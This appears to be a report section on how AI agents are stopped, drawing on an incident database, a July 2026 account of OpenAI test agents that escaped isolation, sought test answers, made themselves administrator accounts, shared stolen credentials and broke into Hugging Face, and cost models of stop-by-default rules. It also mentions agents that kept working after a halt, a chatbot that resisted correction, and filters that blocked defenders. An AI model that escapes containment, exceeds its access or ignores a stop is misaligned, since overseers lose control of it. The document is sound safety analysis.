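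Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, examined what had stopped AI systems that caused harm. The cases came from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms. Perez took 1,400 incidents, removed 187 in which AI was incidental to the harm, and kept 1,213. Nobody and nothing stopped the system in 972 of them, or about 80 per cent. The other 241 stopped in these ways:

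| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A decision by the developer or another private organisation | 76 |
| An order from a government agency | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A cut-off by a platform or cloud provider | 34 |
| A technical cut-off inside the system | 32 |

Two AI models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, separately classified every incident using the same written instructions. They agreed on what, if anything, had stopped the system in about 80 per cent of cases. Because most incidents belong in the "no stop" category, the models would have agreed on some by chance. Corrected for this, their agreement was 0.46, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Perez resolved their disagreements by rules written in advance, and personally decided the disputed cases involving agents or physical harm. After a check of 24 difficult cases on which the models had agreed,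 Perez changed the classification of five.

The 80 per cent does not measure how often stop buttons fail, because many of the harms were over before anyone could have acted, such as a fatal crash in 2016 in which a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a lorry. Perez also did not count it as a stop if a company withdrew a product after the harm was complete. In 632 of the 972 cases, a stop was possible in principle but nobody had the means or authority to carry it out. In the other 340, somebody could have stopped the system but did not.

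The database also contains few cases of a stop working well, because people seldom report harm that did not happen. Suppose that 1,000 systems go wrong and operators quickly stop 900 of them. If the press reports 1 per cent of the stopped cases and half of the others, the database will contain 9 stopped systems and 50 unstopped ones. About 85 per cent of the recorded systems would be unstopped, although operators had stopped 90 per cent of those that went wrong. Perez recognises this bias, which means the study can explain only how reported harms ended.

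The incident collection also contains little about the kind of agent in the experiments. Perez classed 120 incidents as involving agents, but this category includes self-driving cars and patrolling robots. Stops occurred in 32 per cent of these incidents, compared with 18 per cent of those involving other systems. A possible stop was missing in 35 of the agent incidents, and in 30 of these the agent lacked the technology for it. Only six of those 30 involved software agents. The whole collection has only two cases of a system resisting a stop: a robotaxi that drove away from a police officer, and the chatbot Grok, which kept bringing up a political topic after its operators first tried to correct it.

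### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit security flaws and had switched off some of their usual safeguards. It had meant to isolate the agents from the internet, but they got out and searched for answers to the test. According to Perez, investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages and 700 had joined the attack.

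OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* gives most of these dates.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | An alert leads OpenAI's staff to the test, and they decide that they need not stop it |
| 5 July | After another alert, OpenAI takes a compromised service offline and revokes the agents' credentials |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its security tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet through a different flaw |
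| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
| 20 July | OpenAI links it to its own agents and halts the test |
| 29 July | OpenAI finds and shuts down one more version of the main model |

Hugging Face stopped the intrusion on its own systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes closing the way in, rebuilding the affected machines and replacing the stolen credentials. The company could do all this without knowing whose agents had broken in or which model they used.

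Attributing the break-in took longer. OpenAI connected it to its own agents four days after Hugging Face's announcement and a week after the break-in ended, when the two companies found the same stolen credentials in their separate investigations. In its first public account, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the unusual activity internally. That is true of an alert on 19 July, but Hugging Face had already dealt with the intruders by then. Until OpenAI made the connection, Hugging Face could defend itself but could not ask the operator to shut the agents down.

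OpenAI's staff had two earlier chances to stop the test. On 27 June they looked into an alert and left the agents running. A stop-by-default rule would have paused the test at the alert until someone approved continuing. That might have prevented the break-in, but staff who thought a stop unnecessary might have approved the restart within minutes. On 5 July they did intervene, but the tests resumed two days later, and the agents were on the internet the day after that. Requiring permission to continue helps only if the person who gives it has found out why the agents stopped.

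The incident also shows a limit of expiring permissions. OpenAI had issued some of the agents' credentials for another purpose, and others belonged to strangers who had left them exposed on the internet. The agents also created administrator accounts for themselves. OpenAI could revoke the credentials it had issued but not the strangers' passwords, and a lease on the agents would not have made those passwords expire.

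Agents also posted the credentials they found, which let other agents use them. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found keys left over from the earlier activity and used them to regain administrator access to an OpenAI system. To end an agent's access, an operator therefore has to replace every credential the agent could have read or created, including any it passed on. Limiting which networks the agent can reach adds a second barrier that works whatever credentials the agent holds.

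Refusing by default caused an unexpected problem for Hugging Face. When its staff tried to use commercial AI models to analyse the attack, their requests were blocked by the models' safety filters, which could not distinguish defenders from attackers. The staff switched to a model they could run on their own computers and, with its help, worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days.

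The test was unusual, and most deployed agents work under tighter controls. OpenAI later found that its ordinary product software and instructions could make agents more than 100 times less likely to attack the systems around them during this test. OpenAI was measuring its own safeguards, but the result is plausible because the original test had deliberately removed some of them. The result does not cover agents that other companies run with different software.

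### Approving requests without reading them

An approval step gives no protection if the person approves every request, and none of these studies measured how often that happens. Khan showed that SoundGate would carry out a person's decision faithfully, but left open whether the person could decide well in the time available or would grow careless after many requests.

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a guide for the Australian government, that using many agents can overload oversight faster than people can intervene. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that the Hugging Face attack involved tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend. At ten seconds per event, a person would have needed 47 hours without a break to consider the 17,000 recorded events.

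Counting approvals would not measure a reviewer's carelessness, because most requests may deserve approval. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 20 are dangerous. A perfect reviewer approves 98 per cent, and someone who clicks "yes" without reading approves 100 per cent. Their approval rates are almost the same, although the second reviewer has let through every dangerous request. To measure scrutiny, an employer would have to plant some harmless requests that look dangerous and count how many the reviewer refuses. It would also have to vary the number of requests per hour, since a reviewer who does well with ten may do badly with 500.

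### Agreement and gaps

The experiments and incidents both support taking away an agent's access rather than asking it to stop, but the incidents are weak evidence because they include hardly any cases in which someone asked an agent to stop and waited to see what it did. Hugging Face and OpenAI cut off the agents' access, so nobody knows whether asking them to stop would have worked.

They also show that a stop can succeed in one place while work continues elsewhere. Khan saw this with parallel branches in a single program. OpenAI had reported by 23 July that all work with the family of models behind the attack had ended, but it found the last version six days later.

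The experiments and incident records don't show how often stops succeed in everyday use. The experiments have exact counts, but only for short tasks that researchers designed. Incident records involve real harm, but they leave out the runs that people stopped without trouble.

A database of harms also leaves out the useful work that false alarms interrupt. In one large example from June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Perez recounts that the company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone and did not fully restore access until 1 July. Whether or not the order was justified, the stop affected far more people than the order targeted.

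The largest gap is that none of these experiments tested whether agents would stop at a set point if they heard nothing. Munirathinam's halts tested agents that continue by default, and Santos-Grueiro's test with withdrawn approvals came closest to testing the reverse. A direct test would bring agents to a set point and send them a genuine order to continue, a forged one, or nothing. As with SAC's crews, researchers would need about 300 trials without a failure to show that the rate of disobedience was below 1 per cent, but software agents might complete them in an afternoon.

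## When stopping is the safer default for an AI agent

When an agent hears nothing from its operator, stopping will sometimes mean abandoning useful work, and continuing will sometimes cause damage that the operator would have wanted to prevent. The safer default depends on how often each mistake happens and how much harm it does.

### The cost of each default

Suppose an agent reaches a point where someone ought to decide whether it continues. All the figures in this table are invented.

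| Symbol | Meaning | Invented figure |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that the agent should continue | 0.99 |
| q | Chance that a message gets lost | 0.05 |
| H | Cost of halting wrongly | $100 |
| C | Cost of continuing wrongly | $50,000 |
| r | Chance that a reviewer approves a bad continuation | 0.2 |
| m | Chance that nobody notices the agent should stop | 0.5 |

Under stop by default, the agent halts wrongly if it should continue but the approval gets lost. It continues wrongly if it should stop but the reviewer approves anyway. The expected loss is:

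pqH + (1 − p)rC = 0.99 × 0.05 × 100 + 0.01 × 0.2 × 50,000 ≈ $105

Under go by default, the agent continues wrongly if nobody notices the problem, or if someone notices but the stop message gets lost:

(1 − p)(m + (1 − m)q)C = 0.01 × 0.525 × 50,000 ≈ $263

Stopping by default is clearly better here. But if a careless reviewer approves 60 per cent of bad continuations, the expected loss from stopping by default rises to about $305, and going by default becomes better. The two policies have equal expected losses when r is about 0.52.

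Lost messages account for only $5 of the $105, so a more reliable connection would save little. The reviewer matters far more. Under go by default, the operator fails to stop a bad continuation 52.5 per cent of the time. If the reviewer approves bad continuations more often than that, stop by default loses more, however large C is. An operator therefore can't justify an approval step by the high cost of a mistake alone.

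Stopping by default is also a poor choice for routine steps. If the agent should continue 9,999 times in 10,000, stopping by default loses about $6 even with the more careful reviewer, compared with $2.60 for continuing by default.

An operator can combine the rules by requiring approval and also watching for trouble afterwards. If the two safeguards fail independently, the expected loss with the careless reviewer is about $162, lower than under either rule alone. The real benefit would probably be smaller, because a person who has just approved an action may be slow to see that it was a mistake.

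### The case for stopping by default

Stopping by default works even if nobody notices a problem, and people often fail to stop things that are plainly going wrong. Perez describes a man who fell at the bottom of an escalator near Boston in February 2026 and got caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. Airline pilots must abandon a landing if their approach is unstable, but they do so in only about 3 per cent of cases.

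These examples make a high value of m believable for AI agents, though they don't give a specific value. They also suggest that training can lower m. After the man's death, the transit authority ran a campaign about the stop buttons, and when the same escalator trapped another rider in July, someone pressed one within about two minutes.

Agents also lack some of the restraints on human workers. Shajari points out that an employee who has permission to do something may still hold back because of professional duty, supervision or fear of losing a job. Companies can give employees broad permissions partly because they rely on this restraint. They can't assume that an agent will show it, so they have to give agents stricter permissions.

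Reid and colleagues note that agents struggle with long-range planning because they get no feedback on whether a plan is good, and early errors compound with every later step. Making an agent stop at intervals limits how much it can build on an early mistake before someone checks its work.

Railways used a similar rule sixty years before SAC. Perez quotes the Metropolitan Railway's rule book of 1898, which told drivers to stop when their train set off a small explosive charge on the rail, and then to go on cautiously. They had to treat the absence of a further signal as a danger signal.

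### The case against

The main objection is that frequent requests for approval may make reviewers careless, as South warned, and careless review reverses the result of the calculation. Asking less often also has a risk, because *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) points out that too few requests let an agent do irreversible damage. Perez cites a study of 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms, which concluded that the policies relied on checks people could not perform.

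Stopping by default also gives an attacker an easy way to halt useful work. *Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)* (2026) proposes a system in which agents stop if they lose contact with the service that authorises them. The paper acknowledges that anyone who can block the connection, for instance by jamming the network, can halt every agent in the affected area. It accepts this risk even for medical monitoring and power grids, and recommends backup connections.

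In the invented example, this objection is weaker than it looks, because an attacker who blocks every message also blocks every order to stop. The expected loss would be $99 under stop by default, since no bad approvals would get through either, and $500 under go by default. But if a wrongful halt cost $10,000, as it easily might in a hospital, the expected loss would be $9,900 under stop by default and still $500 under go by default. An attacker also has more reason to block messages if that alone would shut down a hospital's computers.

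### Bombers and agents compared

SAC's rule suited bombers because of several features of bombers and their missions, and AI agents share only some of them.

A bomber that turned back could land at a safe base, where ground crews could take charge of its weapons. An agent that only reads documents or writes drafts can stop safely at almost any point, but one that changes other systems may leave them half-changed if it stops.

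Fuel limited how long a bomber could stay in the air, even if headquarters had been destroyed and the crew had no idea what to do. An agent can run for as long as someone pays for its computing, so its operator has to set a limit, such as a lease or a spending cap. Such a limit is less dependable than a limited fuel supply, because it works only if the agent's tools enforce it.

Each flight had one fail-safe point, and the president would have given the decision to send a go-code his full attention. An agent may need hundreds of approvals from someone with other work to do. The chance of a careless approval, r, was therefore probably much lower for bombers than it is for agents. This difference weakens the comparison most, because the danger of a wrongful attack justified SAC's rule only if the people sending the go-code were careful.

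Agents have an advantage over bomber crews in authentication, because a tool can check a digital signature that is far harder to forge than the eight-digit code Ellsberg described. But this protects an agent only if software makes the check. Perez describes how a stranger changed his display name to the name of an agent's owner. The agent then followed his instructions to shut itself down, delete its files and hand over its administrator privileges.

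Positive control also assumed that crews could not issue their own orders, though the pilots at Kunsan could. Agents may be harder to restrict than crews. In the July 2026 incident, OpenAI's agents created administrator accounts for themselves. The operator therefore has to protect the signing key and the renewal service from an agent that may be good at finding security flaws.

### Safe places to stop

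People in other industries have long known that an abrupt stop can do harm. Perez explains that cutting the power to a chemical plant may cause a runaway reaction or release toxic gas. Instead, an automatic system shuts the plant down in a set order until it reaches a defined safe state. A loss of signal commonly starts this sequence, so stopping by default need not mean halting immediately. On modern British trains, if a passenger pulls the alarm between stations, the driver can continue to the next platform, where people can get off safely.

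A system may also need something to keep it safe after it has stopped. In July 2013, a train carrying crude oil was parked on a slope above the town of Lac-Mégantic in Quebec. The engineer had set too few hand brakes to hold the train, so it also relied on its air brakes. When the locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut down its engine, as railway instructions directed. Without the engine running, the air pressure slowly leaked away. The train rolled into the town and derailed, and the fire and explosions killed 47 people.

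To see what a safe stop might mean for an agent, suppose it has to move an online shop's live database of customer records and orders to a new server overnight.

| Stage | If the agent freezes here | What it should do if its permission ends |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Copy the data while the shop uses the old server | The shop works normally, and the copy slowly goes out of date | Stop |
| 2. Block changes on the old server and copy the latest orders | The shop can't take orders | Undo: let the old server accept orders again |
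| 3. Switch the shop's programs to the new server | New orders are split between two servers | Finish the switch |
| 4. Run the shop on the new server and keep the old one as a backup | The shop works normally | Stop |
| 5. Delete the old server's data | The backup may be unusable | Stop, and report what it has deleted |

Suppose the shop takes $2,000 an hour in orders. If the agent freezes in stage 2 at two in the morning and the staff find out at eight, the shop loses $12,000. If H is $12,000 and the other original figures stay the same, the expected loss under stop by default rises from about $105 to $694, compared with $263 under go by default. Stopping is the cheaper default in stage 1 but would be the more expensive one a few minutes later, in stage 2.

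The agent should therefore get permission for stages 2 and 3 together, before it blocks any changes. If these stages normally take five minutes, a 60-second lease could expire partway through, but a ten-minute permission limited to them would leave a margin. However, the operator could then no longer stop the agent within a minute just by not renewing its lease.

If the agent does have to stop in stage 2, it needs permission to undo its work, because it could not reopen the old server if all its permissions had expired. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) solves this by making permission for an action include permission to reverse it later. *AuthGuard-R* (2026) applies a similar idea to robots. When a robot's mission expires, it is still allowed to stop moving, release a dangerous grip, return to a marked safe position or ask for help.

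These exceptions have to be narrow. Otherwise an agent could complete its whole task on the pretext of reaching a safe state, and its operator would struggle to tell this from a real attempt to reach one. Munirathinam faced the same difficulty with the agents that kept working after a halt.

Some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone, and others become harder to undo with time. Once customers have placed orders on the new server, going back to the old one would lose those orders unless the agent first copied them across, so the agent should finish the switch in stage 3. If several agents are working on the same data, reversing one agent's changes may damage another's work.

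Software can make each step of a task safe to interrupt. *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (2026) proves that, in the system it models, stopping and restarting never leaves a single update half-finished. But the task as a whole can still be left half-finished. If the agent stops after fully switching two of the shop's five programs, orders are still going to two places, even though both updates are complete.

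Restarting can also undo a safe stop. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) examines 12 systems that save an agent's progress so it can continue later. Some save the conversation and the list of completed steps but not the state of the files the agent was working on. LangGraph reruns every step after the chosen save point. An agent that stopped safely in stage 4 and resumed from a save point before stage 1 could copy the old data over the new orders. The agent should first check which server the shop is using.

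### Where to put approval points

The best place to ask for approval is a point where the work can wait safely and the next step would be hard to undo. The database move has two such points, just before stage 2 and just before stage 5. At the first, the agent can wait a day with little disruption, because the shop is still running and the agent only has to refresh its copy. At the second, it can wait for weeks. A lost approval at either point causes only a delay, so H is small and little is lost by stopping by default.

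*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sorts an agent's actions into three groups. The agent can search and read without asking. When it makes a reversible change, it tells the user and carries on. Before it deletes data or sends money, it must wait for approval. If none comes, it can ask again, fall back on a safe default or give up.

The scheme is sensible, but the guide classes sending an email as reversible, which is wrong for most emails. It also suggests that designers consider approving an action automatically if users always approve it. Careless users also approve everything, so a designer should test whether users read the requests before removing the check.

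*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) offers a way to estimate how many actions to review. Let a be the share of actions that nobody reviews, c the cost of a review, h the expected harm from an unreviewed action, and β a measure of how much errors spread from one unreviewed action to the next. The cost per action is then:

(1 − a)c + ah(1 + βa)

If errors do not spread, it is best to review every action when the harm from a single error, h, is greater than the burden of a review, c, and to review none otherwise. If errors do spread, some review can be worthwhile even when h is less than c. The best share to leave unreviewed is (c − h)/(2βh), as long as that is between zero and one. In one example, where h is a third of c, it is best to review about a fifth of the actions.

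In that example, reviewing a fifth of the actions costs only about 3 per cent less than reviewing none. The formula assumes that reviewers catch every error, so careless reviewers could easily eliminate that saving. It also treats all actions alike, so it can indicate how many to review but not which ones.

Designers can also reduce the number of decisions by having the agent ask about several actions at once. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes systems that ask the user to approve a whole plan. The programming agent Devin asks for approval of its plan and then of the finished code. This brings an agent closer to the bomber's single decision, though an early approval may be out of date by the time the agent acts on it.

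An agent that has stopped a task to wait for an answer can still do harmless work, such as searching for the answer itself. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) analyses a mathematical model of an agent that needs missing information. In the model, the best policy is to search until a certain number of attempts have failed, and then ask a person. In one worked example, the agent should keep searching while it waits for a reply, until five searches have failed.

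A refusal doesn't have to end the task. Without telling the agents, Santos-Grueiro withdrew their approval to publish code to a live system, and the tool refused all 12 attempts. In 11 cases the agents published to a test system instead, which their instructions named as an alternative and which they had separate permission to use.

### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to have a stop button or something similar that lets the system "come to a halt in a safe state". An amendment signed on 8 July 2026 postponed the requirement to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as remote biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Most systems already in use by those dates will have to comply only if their designs later change significantly. Providers and users of high-risk systems intended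 for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were not ready. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one of the standards, the one on quality management.

Perez points out that the Act does not define a safe state or explain how a system should reach one. Whether a system reaches one may depend on which part someone stops. In the database move, stopping the AI model might leave the surrounding program carrying out commands it had already received. Cutting the power would stop that program but might destroy the records of how far the move had got.

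Article 14 allows a system to keep running until someone stops it, so the stop button it requires helps only if someone notices a problem. Another article requires an organisation using a high-risk system to suspend it if there is reason to think it presents a risk, but this also depends on someone noticing. The Act does not settle who may order a halt, what evidence they need, or when the system may restart.

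Few other laws cover the subject. Perez examined 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding stop requirements in only seven. Three of those provide a way to stop a running system: the EU's AI Act, a South Korean law and a Vietnamese one. A California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 would have required developers to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure, which amounts to asking how large H is.

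Another California bill, which also failed to become law, came closer to requiring an AI to stop by default. If a user of a companion chatbot showed credible signs of crisis twice within 72 hours, the chatbot would have had to stop replying until a human moderator reviewed the case. A slow review would have left a person in distress without a reply.
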